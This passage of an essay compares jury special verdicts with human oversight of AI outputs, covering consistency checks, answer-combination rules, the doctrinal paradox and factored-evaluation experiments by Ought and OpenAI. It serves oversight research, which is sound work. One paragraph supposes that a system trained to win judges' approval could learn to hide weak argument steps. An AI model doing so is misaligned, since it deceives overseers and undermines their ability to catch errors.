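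Reliable figures on how often jurors' answers conflict in court do not seem to exist, in Texas or anywhere else, so it is hard to say how much of the failure was due to jurors. A simple calculation suggests that conflicts would have been common even with very careful jurors. Suppose that a form contains ten separate pairs of questions, that the two answers in each pair must agree, and that jurors get each answer wrong only 2% of the time, independently. Each pair will conflict about 4% of the time, but about a third of the forms will contain at least one conflict. If every conflict means a retrial, about a third of the cases will have to be tried again despite the low error rate.

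### Answers that are consistent because jurors want a result

A form without contradictions may still contain answers that the jurors didn't believe. In 1973 Lester Zygmanik walked into a New Jersey hospital with a shotgun under his coat and killed his brother George, who had been paralysed in a motorcycle accident a few days before. George had begged him to do it. The jury acquitted Lester on grounds of temporary insanity. The jurors may have believed that grief had destroyed his ability to reason, but he had brought the gun and hidden it. It is at least as likely that they didn't want to punish him and insanity was the only legal excuse available.

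Jurors who acquit out of mercy with a plain "not guilty" don't have to give a false reason. But if they must answer a question such as "Did he know that what he was doing was wrong?", jurors who think he knew but want him to go free have to write down something they don't believe. They will probably make their other answers match, so a consistency check would miss the false answer.

We usually have to guess at the motive, but in one case a juror described it. Prison Legal News' *Confusion over Insanity Defense Leads One Jury* describes a Milwaukee jury that considered whether a man named Popp, who had killed three people, was sane. The jurors first answered that he was mentally ill and that his illness had kept him from knowing that his actions were wrong or from resisting them, which amounts to insanity in Wisconsin. The judge sent them back with a new form, and this time they answered that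 he could have known or could have stopped himself. The foreman later said that the jury had wanted Popp to go to prison.

The jurors may have misread the first form and then corrected their mistake. Or they may have answered it honestly, realised what result their answers would produce, and changed them. Either way, the second form matched the result they wanted, and nobody who saw only that form would have suspected a problem.

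One possible defence is to hide the consequences of each answer from jurors. Texas's 1988 rule, as reproduced by South Texas College of Law, generally forbids judges from telling jurors the effect of their answers. But jurors who don't know the effect will guess. An article carried by the Illinois State Bar Association argues that many jurors wrongly think an insanity verdict means immediate release, and that they may adjust their insanity findings to prevent it. The article relies more on courtroom experience than on data, but if it is right, jurors who aren't told the consequences can still slant their answers, based on a mistaken idea of what those consequences are.

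### Does the form cause the mistake or expose it?

In 1920, the law professor Edson Sunderland made the classic argument for exposing jurors' errors. The Second Circuit's *Skidmore v. Baltimore & OR Co* (1948) quotes his description of the general verdict as a compound of the facts, the law and the application of one to the other. Jurors can go wrong on any of the three, and nobody can separate them afterwards to find the error. He compared the result to a pronouncement from the oracle at Delphi. In the passage that Walker quotes, Sunderland adds that people easily make mistakes when they deal with a mass of facts at once, and that a special verdict forces them to consider the details.

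On this view, the form revealed that Gallick's jurors were confused about what the railway could have foreseen. With a general verdict, they would have been just as confused, but Gallick would have won and the railway would have had no evidence of the confusion. The *Skidmore* court also cites a judge named Rossman, who wrote that people who had interviewed jurors in scores of trials found that many general verdicts completely ignored the main issues. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits the apparent neglect of malice in the maid's lawsuit.

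The opposite view is that the form itself confuses people. Gallick's jurors may have held a sensible opinion, that the pool was a disgrace and the railway should have drained it, and then had trouble with the word "injury". The jurors in Jarvis's case may also have had a sensible opinion. An expert for Ford testified that, as far as he knew, the company had not tested for the fault her expert suspected. A layperson could reasonably call that a careless design process without being sure that the design was defective.

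Both explanations are probably right some of the time, but court records can't be used to tell them apart because nobody knows the true answers. Researchers could test them by giving people a case with known facts and two versions of the form, one in legal terms and one in plain language. If the plain version produced fewer conflicts and more correct answers, the legal wording was causing mistakes. If conflicts fell but accuracy didn't improve, the plain wording would only have hidden the mistakes.

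### How much a conflict tells you

Suppose an overseer answers two yes-or-no questions whose correct answers must agree, and gets each one wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, both answers are right in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong in 1% (0.1 × 0.1). In the other 18%, one is right and one is wrong, so the answers conflict.

This is a very good error detector. Out of 100 cases, the developer would send the 18 conflicts to an expert and accept the other 82, of which only one would be wrong. The error rate among accepted cases would fall from 10% to about 1.2%. Without an expert, a conflict is much less useful because each of the two answers is equally likely to be wrong, which would leave the developer in the same position as the justices in *Gallick*.

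The benefit disappears as the errors become linked. In the middle row below, each question has a 10% error rate. A shared cause, such as a misunderstood term, makes both answers wrong in 5% of cases, and independent errors account for the rest.

| Errors on the two questions | Both right | Conflict | Both wrong | Wrong answers among those that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81% | 18% | 1% | 1.2% |
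| Half shared | 85.3% | 9.5% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Completely shared | 90% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

The overseer's accuracy on each question is the same in all three rows. In the last row, the overseer looks the most reliable because the answers never conflict, but checking for conflicts therefore catches none of the mistakes. A low rate of conflict is reassuring only if the developer has another reason to think the errors are independent.

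### Repeating questions in AI evaluation

An AI developer can add a second question that asks the same thing, which takes an overseer a few seconds, and if the answers conflict, the item only needs another look. This is harder in court, where a jury can hardly be asked the same thing several times and conflicting answers may lead to a new trial.

A question that checks an earlier answer should require different work from the original question. Asking the hospital manager "Does the summary mention every serious side effect?" twice will mostly measure whether the manager remembers the first answer. Asking later for a list of any serious side effects the summary leaves out would be better. If the manager said yes and then lists an omission, at least one answer is wrong. This will catch lapses of attention and misread questions, but not a manager's ignorance of which side effects are serious.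 A second person might help with that, as long as the two don't share the same misconception.

A group's answers can also contradict each other even when each member's answers are consistent, because of how the group combines its votes.

When the judge is a model, a developer can repeat questions thousands of times without letting it see its earlier answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues asked models which of two similar answers was better, then swapped the order and asked again. GPT-4, the most consistent of the models, gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. The researchers suggested counting a win only when the judge preferred the same answer both times, and calling everything else a tie. Those models are now old, but the test is still useful because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

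The same idea works when the system being checked is better than any available expert. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested a chess engine that plays far better than people do. The engine rated some positions quite differently from their mirror images, although the two should be equally good. Even a person who could never beat the engine can see that at least one of the ratings must be wrong. The researchers stress that such checks can prove that a system has made an error, but not that it is right.

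Some evidence also links consistency to accuracy. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, had models estimate the probabilities of logically related events. A forecaster that gives an event a 60% chance of happening, for example, should give it a 40% chance of not happening. Models with more consistent forecasts tended to predict the outcomes more accurately. This is a correlation across forecasters, so it does not show that making one forecaster more consistent would make it more accurate. A model could learn to repeat its first answer whatever the evidence, much as a jury can adjust its findings to fit the result it wants.

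Developers should therefore be careful about showing an overseer two conflicting answers and asking for a correction, because the overseer can fix the form by changing whichever answer is more convenient, as Popp's jury may have done. It would be safer to keep the original answers and have someone else examine the work without seeing them. A developer who has planted known errors can then count how often both of the overseer's original answers were wrong. If each is wrong 10% of the time and both are wrong in far more than the 1% of cases expected if the errors were independent, the two questions share errors, and agreement between the answers is weaker evidence that they are right than it seems.

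## Turning the answers into a verdict

An overseer can answer a list of questions well and still end up with the wrong verdict if the answers are combined badly. Good answers can make up for a bad one under a weighted sum, such as a rubric's points, but not under the weakest-link rule. Alternatively, the overseer can review the answers and give whatever overall verdict seems right.

### How strict should the rule be?

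Suppose a form has five questions, and an overseer correctly passes sound work on each one 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, sound work passes all five questions only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

Now suppose the work has one flaw, and the overseer catches it 70% of the time. The work then passes the question about that flaw 30% of the time and all of the other four questions 66% of the time, so it passes all five about 20% of the time.

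A weighted sum would be less strict. If each question is worth 20 points, work can fail one question and still pass with a pass mark of 80, or fail two with a pass mark of 60. The table uses the same error rates and adds a worse piece of work, with three separate flaws.

| Rule | Sound work accepted | Work with one flaw accepted | Work with three flaws accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass all five (weakest link) | 59% | 20% | 2% |
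| Pass at least four (80 points) | 92% | 74% | 18% |
| Pass at least three (60 points) | 99% | 96% | 57% |

If a single flaw makes the work unacceptable, the weakest-link rule is much better at telling good work from bad. It accepts sound work 39 percentage points more often than flawed work, compared with only 18 for the 80-point rule. If the overseer only needs to reject work with several flaws, the 80-point rule is better, with a gap of 74 percentage points compared with 57 for the weakest-link rule. The right rule therefore depends on whether one flaw is enough to make the work unacceptable. Leaving one side effect out of a drug trial summary could harm a patient even if the rest is accurate, but an essay with one clumsy paragraph can still be good.

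With a weighted sum, some flaws can be enough to fail an answer while others only lower its score. In the rubric for the drug trial summary, matching figures were worth 40 points out of 100 and the pass mark was 75. A summary with a wrong figure could score at most 60, so it would fail even if everything else was right.

Adding questions makes the weakest-link rule stricter. With ten questions and the same 90% accuracy, only 35% of sound work would pass. An overseer would have to answer each question correctly about 98% of the time for 90% of sound work to pass a five-question form. A developer who adds a question to catch one more kind of flaw should check how much sound work the new question causes overseers to reject.

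### The conjunction problem

So far each answer has been a plain yes or no. But an overseer is often only fairly sure of an answer, and legal scholars have argued for decades about how to combine several uncertain answers.

In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised what scholars now call the conjunction problem. Suppose a plaintiff must prove two independent facts, and the evidence makes each 60% likely. Each is more likely than not, so the plaintiff seems to have proved both. But the chance that both are true is only 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. With three such facts, as in a negligence case where the plaintiff must prove carelessness, causation and damage, it falls to about 22%.

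Cohen doubted that legal proof was a matter of mathematical probability. In another of his puzzles, 1,000 people are watching a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid to enter. The chance that any given spectator didn't pay is 50.1%, which seems to entitle the organisers to win a lawsuit against every spectator, including the 499 who paid.

Schwartz and Sober (2017), in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, trace the conjunction problem to two assumptions about the law. The first is that a plaintiff wins by proving each element of the claim to the required standard, and the second is that a plaintiff wins by proving the whole claim to that standard. A plaintiff who proves two elements to a probability of 60% each can meet the first condition but fail the second.

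Schwartz and Sober mainly reply that the first assumption need not be part of the law. Proving each element may be necessary for a plaintiff to win without being sufficient, so jurors could find each element more likely than not and still reject the claim because they doubt the whole. The legal scholar Dale Nance had made this point briefly about thirty years earlier. Schwartz and Sober examined jury instructions across the United States and found that most allow this reading. But they concede that special verdicts make matters less clear. The reply helps least there, because jurors who only answer separate questions can't say that they doubt the claim as a whole, and a judge who sees every question answered in the plaintiff's favor will normally enter judgment for the plaintiff.

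Schwartz and Sober also point out that the elements of a real claim are seldom independent, so the right way to combine two of them is to multiply the probability of the first by the probability of the second given that the first is true. If there is a 60% chance that a driver was speeding, and a 90% chance that the driver caused the crash given speeding, the chance of both is 54%, which is enough to win. Accounting for dependence narrows the problem a good deal but can't remove it entirely, because two facts can never be more likely together than the less likely one is alone.

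Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argue instead that jurors should pick the most plausible of the accounts on offer, and that they already do. In an example from Irvine's *Paradoxes and Probabilities* (2024), a juror thinks the plaintiff's account is 35% likely, the defendant's 25% likely, and some other explanation 40% likely. The plaintiff wins because the juror has to decide for one side. This may describe what juries do, but it would be a poor standard for an overseer. The hospital manager isn't choosing between two parties, and a 35% chance that a summary is reliable is too low to justify relying on it.

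*Conjunction of Evidence and Multivalent Logic* (2014) gives a more radical reply, arguing that the paradox comes from classical logic and its theory of probability, and that a logic with degrees of truth resolves it. In the usual version of such a logic, a combined statement is as true as its least true part, so two elements at 0.6 give a claim at 0.6. This fits the instruction to prove each element. But if 0.6 means that such facts turn out to be true 60% of the time, and the two facts are independent, only 36 of every 100 plaintiffs in this position deserve to win, whichever logic the court uses.

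An AI developer usually cares about this kind of frequency. If the hospital manager passes the drug trial summary on each of four independent questions because "yes" seems more likely than not, the chance that the summary is sound could be as low as one in sixteen. The manager would need to be about 84% sure of each answer to be 50% sure of the whole summary, and about 97% sure of each to be 90% sure of the whole. The developer could relax these standards if the answers tend to be right or wrong together, but would first need evidence that they do.

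### How people combine the parts themselves

In 2017, Schwartz and Sober knew of no empirical studies showing that juries reward undeserving plaintiffs because of the conjunction problem. They thought courts should wait for such evidence before changing jury instructions. Irvine's four studies provide some of the missing evidence about how laypeople reason, although the participants decided alone and the cases were short.

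In the first study, 766 people read about a man who discovered a plumbing problem in the house he had just bought and sued the seller for calling the plumbing "excellent". Some had to consider two elements of the claim and others four. The average estimate of the chance that the buyer had proved his case was 66% with two elements and 68% with four. If people had multiplied the probabilities of the elements, the extra elements should have lowered their estimates. Participants were paying attention to the evidence, because their average estimate rose from 53% when the buyer's case was weak to 82% when it was strong.

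In a later study, Irvine gave 251 people the probability of each of two elements and asked for the probability of the whole claim. Each person judged twelve cases after being told that the elements were independent. If the elements are at 60% and 70%, multiplying gives 42% and averaging gives 65%. Irvine matched each person to the method that best fitted their answers. A majority, 139 people, averaged, while only 21 multiplied and 45 had no clear method. A short lesson on probability helped a little: 12% of people multiplied when the lesson came before the task, compared with 4% when it came afterwards.

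Averaging is especially risky when a single flaw should decide the verdict. If one element is 90% likely and the other 40%, the plaintiff has failed to prove the second and should lose, yet the average of 65% would favor the plaintiff. Participants' verdicts matched their own overall estimates in about eleven of the twelve cases, but in only about nine did they match a check of whether both elements were more likely than not. This suggests that some participants let a strong element make up for one the plaintiff hadn't proved.

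Participants still tended to average when they answered the sub-questions first. In the last study, Irvine described the evidence in words such as "somewhat likely" and asked 124 of the participants to give each element a number before judging the whole. Seventy-five of them averaged and six multiplied. A developer who has overseers fill in a form and then give a free verdict may therefore get something close to a weighted sum, even when the instructions call for a weakest-link rule.

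### The maid's four answers

The first experiment in *Diverging Decisions?* illustrates a weakest-link rule with real answers, because the maid needed all four answers to go her way to win her defamation suit. Of the 71 people who used the special verdict, 67.6% sided with her on whether there was a defamatory statement, 67.6% on injury, 49.3% on malice and 83.1% on whether the statement was true.

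The share of people who found for the maid depends on how their four answers were related, as well as on these rates. It can't be higher than 49.3%, because everyone who rejected malice ruled out liability. If the answers were unrelated, it would be 0.676 × 0.676 × 0.493 × 0.831, or 18.7%. The actual share was 38%, about twice as high, because people who favoured the maid on one question tended to favour her on the others.

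Some of this overlap is reasonable, since the questions concern the same conversation and someone who doubts there was a defamatory statement should also doubt that it did any harm. Some of it may come from people adjusting their answers to fit the conclusion they favour. We can't tell from the rates how much comes from each. Either way, a developer who multiplied the pass rates for separate questions could badly underestimate how much work would pass the whole form.

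It is also possible to see what would have happened under a more forgiving rule. One person left the last question blank, and the other 70 divide up like this:

| Answers against the maid | People | Share of all 71 for the maid if the rule tolerates this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 38% |
| One | 15 | 59% |
| Two | 9 | 72% |
| Three | 16 | 94% |
| Four | 3 | 99% |

About 76% of the people who gave general verdicts found for the maid. A rule applied to the special verdict answers would come close to that figure only if it let her win despite two answers against her. So the people who gave general verdicts may have let the strong parts of her case make up for the weak ones, as most of Irvine's participants did. They may also have had fewer doubts, because nobody had asked them about malice separately. We can't rule that out, because no group answered the four questions and then gave a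 free verdict. Adding such a group would be an easy way to find out how much of the difference comes from the combination rule.

### Formulas against intuition

There is good evidence from outside the courtroom that simple formulas combine information better than people do. In 1979, the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that even crude formulas, such as one that gives every item the same weight, tend to predict outcomes like students' grades better than experts who weigh the items in their heads. In 2013, Nathan Kuncel and colleagues pooled studies of hiring and university admissions and found that combining the information by formula instead of judgment improved predictions of job performance by more than 50%, even when the people judging knew the job and the organisation well.

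A formula's advantage is that it treats the same answers the same way every time. A person may give more weight to punctuality on Monday than on Friday, or let a pleasant manner count when it shouldn't.

However, these studies mostly concern predictions in which each item adds something to the total. A student with weak test scores but excellent grades may do well, so adding up the items makes sense. Adding them up makes much less sense when a single error ruins the work. Dawes's results support using a fixed rule, but they don't show that the rule should be a weighted sum.

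A formula's designers also have to know which items matter and which way each should move the verdict, and they usually learn this from past cases whose outcomes are known. A developer may have no such cases for a new kind of AI output. And a formula cannot correct bad answers to the items.

Intuition may still help after the separate scores are written down, as it did in Kahneman's army interviews. An overseer could likewise answer the questions, use a fixed rule to turn the answers into a verdict, and then record any remaining doubt about the work as a whole. The developer could send doubtful cases to an expert. This would keep a good overall impression from overriding a fatal flaw, but it would also mean more checking of sound work.

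### When a group's answers don't add up

Combining answers is even harder when several people judge the same thing. Suppose three jurors in the maid's case disagree only about whether the statement injured her and whether her employer acted with malice, and she must prove both.

| | Did the statement injure her? | Did he act with malice? | Should she win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror 1 | Yes | No | No |
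| Juror 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Juror 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every juror is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict its verdict. The maid wins if the jury votes on each question and the judge derives the outcome, but she loses by two votes to one if the jurors vote on the verdict. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this problem, now known as the doctrinal paradox, in their work on courts with several judges. According to *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010), they admitted that they had no clear idea what a court should do about it.

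The paradox arose in the US Supreme Court case *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), which *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) uses as its example. Five of the nine justices thought that a government informant had coerced Fulminante's confession, and five thought that using a coerced confession at his trial could not be dismissed as harmless. Only four thought both, so the other five would have denied him a new trial by their own reasoning. He got one because Justice Kennedy, who didn't think the confession had been coerced, accepted the majority's view on that point. In effect, the Court voted on each question separately and derived the outcome from the two majority findings.

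The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit later showed that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Under reasonable assumptions, no method of combining people's opinions on the questions and the conclusion can guarantee consistent group answers, except in trivial cases. A court or a developer therefore has to choose whether the answers or the verdicts take priority.

The answers in the maid's case came within one vote of producing the paradox. If the 71 people with the special verdict had formed one jury and voted question by question, the maid would have won easily on three questions and lost on malice by 36 votes to 35. If one of the eight people who rejected her claim on malice alone had changed that answer, she would have won on every question, although only 28 of the 71 would have thought that she should win.

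### Which vote is more often right?

*Democracy and Argument*, by Bovens and Rabinowicz, compares the two ways of voting when there is a correct answer to find. Its example is a university department deciding whether someone deserves a permanent post, which requires both good teaching and good research. The full version is *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions* (2006).

Suppose three jurors are judging a claim that is true only if two unrelated facts are both true, and each fact is as likely to be true as false. Each juror judges each fact correctly 70% of the time, independently of the other jurors and of the other fact. The chance that a majority is right about one fact is 78.4% (34.3% that all three are right plus 44.1% that exactly two are). If the claim is true and the jury votes on each fact separately, it accepts the claim only if it gets both facts right, which happens 61.5% of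 the time (0.784 × 0.784).

If the jurors vote on the verdict instead, each one supports a true claim only after judging both facts correctly, which happens 49% of the time. A majority of three such jurors accepts the claim 48.5% of the time. Similar calculations for false claims give these results:

| | Voting on each question | Voting on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 61.5% | 48.5% |
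| False claims rejected | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| All claims judged correctly | 80.7% | 80.9% |

Overall accuracy is about 81% whether the jury votes on each question or on the verdict, but this measure is misleading here. Three quarters of the claims are false, because both facts have to be true, so a jury that rejected everything would be right 75% of the time. A single juror working alone would do slightly worse, at 74.5%. A better measure is the share of true claims accepted minus the share of false claims accepted. This gap is about 49 percentage points when the jury votes on each question and about 40 when it votes on the verdict.

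Voting on the verdict is about as accurate overall as voting on each question, partly through luck. If the statement injured the maid but was made without malice, a juror who gets both facts wrong will still correctly say that she should lose. Bovens and Rabinowicz show that voting on each question is always better at reaching the right verdict for the right reasons. In this example it does so 61.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for voting on the verdict. A correct verdict reached for the wrong reasons is of little use to a developer who wants to tell an AI system what to fix.

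The difference grows with the size of the group. *The doctrinal paradox* (Alabert and Farré, 2018) gives the figures for eleven people, and the other rows use the same formulas. Each person is still right about each fact 70% of the time. The false claims here are the hardest to reject because one of the two facts is true.

| Group size | Voting on each question: true claims accepted | Voting on each question: false claims accepted | Voting on the verdict: true claims accepted | Voting on the verdict: false claims accepted |
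|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61% | 17% | 49% | 11% |
| 11 | 85% | 7% | 47% | 1% |
| 101 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | 42% | Almost 0% |

Adding jurors makes voting on each question more accurate for both true and false claims, but it makes voting on the verdict worse at accepting true claims. Each juror is slightly more likely than not to reject a true claim, and a larger group is more likely to have a majority that rejects it. The threshold is an accuracy of about 71% on each question, where a juror has an even chance of answering both correctly (0.707 × 0.707 ≈ 0.5). Above it, a large enough group will nearly always accept true claims under either voting method. If a claim depends on four facts, the threshold rises to about 84%.

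Alabert and Farré prove that, on these assumptions, voting on each question produces the wider gap between true and false claims for any odd number of jurors who are better than chance. But voting on the verdict can be better if accepting a false claim is worse than rejecting a true one. Suppose a hospital weights the rate of wrongly accepting summaries three times as heavily as the rate of wrongly rejecting them. With three overseers, voting on each question is then better only if they are right more than 75% of the time on each one. With eleven, the cutoff is below 65%. Bovens and Rabinowicz likewise find that voting on the verdict does best in small groups of less competent people, when few of the claims are true.

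These calculations depend heavily on people judging independently, and adding people won't correct a misconception they all share. A large group's advantage is therefore likely to be smaller in practice than in the table. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that majorities can still be more reliable than individuals when people influence each other, as long as the influence isn't too strong.

### How often the choice matters

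In this example, when the claim is true, the two methods disagree 13% of the time with three jurors and 38% of the time with eleven. The methods may disagree less often in real groups, because members discuss the case and tend to hold similar views. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) says it is unclear whether the paradox is a significant concern in practice.

Unanimous juries avoid the paradox when they find for the plaintiff, because if every juror answers every question in the plaintiff's favor, every juror also supports the verdict. The paradox can arise when a jury may answer each question by majority, as juries in Spain do and as the special-verdict juries did in the Zoom experiment with the maid's case. But it can't explain why the maid won in only two of those 27 juries. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* points out that any claim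 that wins a majority vote on the verdict will also win when the same people vote on each question. So voting by question could only have helped her compared with a majority vote on the verdict. Her losses must have come from the way jurors answered the questions, or from the stricter attitude that the form encouraged.

Voting on each question gives jurors more room to vote tactically. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that someone who wants to defeat a claim can vote against a part of it that they believe. For example, a juror who doubts only that there was malice, and expects to be outvoted on that question, could vote that the maid was not injured.

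The wording of the form can also decide the outcome. Suppose three overseers check the drug trial summary. One notices a missing side effect, another thinks the trial doesn't support the conclusion, and the third finds nothing wrong. The summary passes each question by two votes to one, so it passes the form, although two of the three overseers would reject it. If the form had combined the two questions into one ("Does the summary leave out a serious side effect or draw an unsupported conclusion?"), the same overseers would have failed it. Bovens and Rabinowicz describe this as an instability in voting on the parts, because the result can depend on how finely the question is divided.

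The developer doesn't need a vote on the missing side effect. The overseer who noticed it can point to the line in the report, and anyone can check whether the summary mentions it. Outvoting that overseer would discard the most useful answer on the three forms. Whether the trial supports the conclusion is harder to check against the text, so the number of people who agree and their knowledge of trials matter more for that question.

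## Judges who see only one part of an argument

In factored evaluation, each judge sees only one step of an argument and the material needed to assess it. One judge might decide whether a quotation supports a claim, while another decides whether several such claims support a broader one. By contrast, a juror who fills in a special verdict form has heard the whole trial.

Showing each judge only one part of an argument is attractive for AI oversight because AI systems can produce more than anyone can read. If a system defends its answer with a thousand-page argument, no overseer could master it all, but a thousand overseers could perhaps check a page each. Seeing less might also make people's answers more independent. If someone only compares a figure in the drug trial summary with a figure in the report, a clear opening paragraph can't lead them to give the summary's figure the benefit of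 the doubt. And judges who don't know what the argument is for can't slant their answers toward a result they want. Special verdict forms are meant to prevent that slanting but often don't.

The obvious danger is that a step may look sound only because the judge can't see the rest.

### An experiment with film reviews

The most direct test with human judges is *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), by William Saunders and colleagues at Ought, a research organisation that studied how people could divide up complex thinking. The experiment used film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert, defined as someone who had read the whole review, wrote a claim about it that they could call true or false with at least 90% confidence. One claim was that the film took a progressive stance on gender relations.

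The expert then built a tree-shaped argument for the claim, even if the claim was false. A few subclaims supported the main claim at the top, and short quotations from the review supported each subclaim. A second expert, who had also read the review, added rebuttal quotations to show that a step failed or that a supporting quotation was out of context.

Each judge saw one step and gave a probability from 0% to 100%. Some judges saw a subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals, and said how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims, and said how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. At least four people judged every step. The analysis covered 2,722 judgments of 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones.

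The researchers also tested two simpler versions. In one, judges saw the main claim without any evidence. In the other, they also saw quotations for and against the claim, but no subclaims. The version with subclaims had about four steps per tree.

To reach a verdict, the researchers used a weakest-link rule, so one failed step was enough to reject the claim. But they first had to decide when a step failed, given that several people had judged it and disagreed. They picked a percentile of the judges' estimates, such as the 25th, and a threshold that it had to exceed. These were the results with the settings they chose:

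| What judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| Claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| One step of a tree with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

The first two rows include two more claims than the third.

Without evidence, people were guessing, and their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims. Accuracy was still 0.55 because the decision rule rejected almost every claim, and about half were false. Evidence made the procedure better at separating true claims from false ones. The share of true claims accepted minus the share of false claims accepted rose from 8 percentage points with no evidence to 28 with quotations and 38 with the full tree.

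However, these figures overstate performance. The researchers chose the percentile and threshold separately for each version after seeing the data, looking for settings that accepted as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. With so few claims, some settings will look good by luck. Three other settings for the full tree gave accuracies of 0.55, 0.59 and 0.67. For a fair test, they would need to choose the settings on one set of claims and measure accuracy on another.

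The apparent advantage of the full tree over quotations alone is even less certain, because it amounts to a difference of about two claims. Judges who assessed the main claim in the full tree could also see up to 400 characters of subclaims, while judges in the simpler version saw only 200 characters of quotations. The experiment therefore can't show whether adding a level to the argument helped.

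### Why false claims got through

The judges' estimates for the same step varied widely. On most steps the average estimate was above 50%, even when the expert had deliberately written a false claim, so relying on the average would have meant accepting many false claims.

The best setting for the full tree avoided this by using the 1st percentile, which is close to the lowest estimate anyone gave. Each tree received about 32 judgments, so one very sceptical person could in effect get the whole claim rejected. This applies a weakest-link rule to judges as well as to steps, and it would become stricter with every extra judge. This rule explains why the procedure accepted fewer than half of the true claims.

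The researchers examined the errors at a less extreme setting, the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50%, where the procedure accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. In eight of the nine false claims, judges had failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. Individual steps were also too complex in eight of the nine.

One false claim was that a film was about a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations from the review described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", so a judge could easily picture teenagers. The rest of the review made it clear that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the clues were too scattered to fit into a 200-character rebuttal.

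Another claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. In fact, the reviewer was glad that the film's artistic view of history had spread. The subclaims were that the reviewer stressed the film's politics, described its politically charged reception and was excited that it was spreading. These seemed to support the claim, and judges didn't notice that they failed to prove it. The rebutter couldn't point this out either, because the rules allowed only quotations, and no quotation could show that the subclaims didn't prove the claim.

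Ought's researchers proposed letting rebutters make claims of their own, which would probably have helped here but would help less when evidence is spread thinly over a whole text. For example, a reviewer can spend a paragraph describing a character's small humiliations in a way that makes it clear the film is good, without saying so in any one sentence. Six of the 12 true claims that the procedure rejected had ambiguous or indirect evidence of this kind. Mistakes by the experts who had built the trees also contributed to eight of the 12 rejections.

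The person or system that splits up an argument therefore needs to do it skillfully and, preferably, honestly. The experts in this experiment defended false claims as part of their role, but a system trained to win judges' approval might become much better than they were at hiding a weak step.

### The comparison nobody ran

No group of judges in Ought's experiment read the whole review and gave one verdict. The reviews might total 5,000 characters, which takes a few minutes to read. The experts whose opinions served as the correct answers had judged from the whole review, so ordinary readers of the full text would quite likely have done better than 69%. That would not have refuted factored evaluation, which is meant for material too long or too difficult for one person, and the short reviews were a stand-in for such material. But without such a group, the experiment shows only that people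 judge claims better with some evidence than with none, not that splitting the evidence among them is a good use of their time.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a study that would fill this gap. Some participants would review a claim whole, and others would review it in parts using a fixed collection of evidence. Both groups would have matched claims, the same tools and the same total budget, including time spent choosing questions and finding evidence. Counting that time matters because Ought's method needed two experts to read each review and prepare the argument before any judge saw it. The study would also record wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims separately.

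A proper comparison group matters because plausible forms of help often do nothing. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested two simple procedures for helping people check an AI system's answers and found no overall advantage for either. In the main experiment, people became more confident in the system's answers after doing research online, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues caution that these results provide little evidence about more elaborate procedures.

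Ought's researchers acknowledged other weaknesses. The same employee usually wrote both the claim and the argument for it, with instructions to choose claims that suited a tree with subclaims. Some judges saw several steps of the same tree, although the researchers tried to prevent this. The researchers hoped to later test much deeper trees and claims about whole collections of books. Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) announced the results. In a later comment on it, Wei Dai wrote that the results did not seem very conclusive and that he could find no further updates.

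### Summaries of books that the judges had not read

OpenAI tried a related method on a larger scale the following year. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging more than 100,000 words. The model could take in only about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so a program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book.

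People supervised the training one piece at a time. They read a passage, compared two summaries of it and chose the better one. At later stages, they compared summaries of summaries. They judged each summary only against the text it summarized, so they never needed to read the whole book. Training on people's judgments of whole-book summaries would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

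To check the final summaries, the researchers had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 in full and rate the summaries from 1 to 7. The model had never seen these books. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for more than 15%, but on average its summaries were much worse than human-written ones. The whole-book summaries also got significantly lower ratings than any of the separate pieces.

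This drop suggests a risk for factored evaluation. A mistake low in the tree becomes part of the source text for the next level, where a judge will approve any summary that repeats it faithfully. For example, the model saw only a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and it reported a marriage proposal. A person checking the next level's summary against this one could not detect the mistake. Wu and colleagues also point to details that seem trivial until the end of a mystery, and to love or resentment that builds through many moments, each too minor for a chapter summary.

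As a test of AI, the experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because later models can read a whole book at once. It also didn't test human accuracy, because it had no comparison group that read the books before supervising the same training. But the problem it addressed remains, because people still can't read a long novel in a few minutes.

### Later experiments with people

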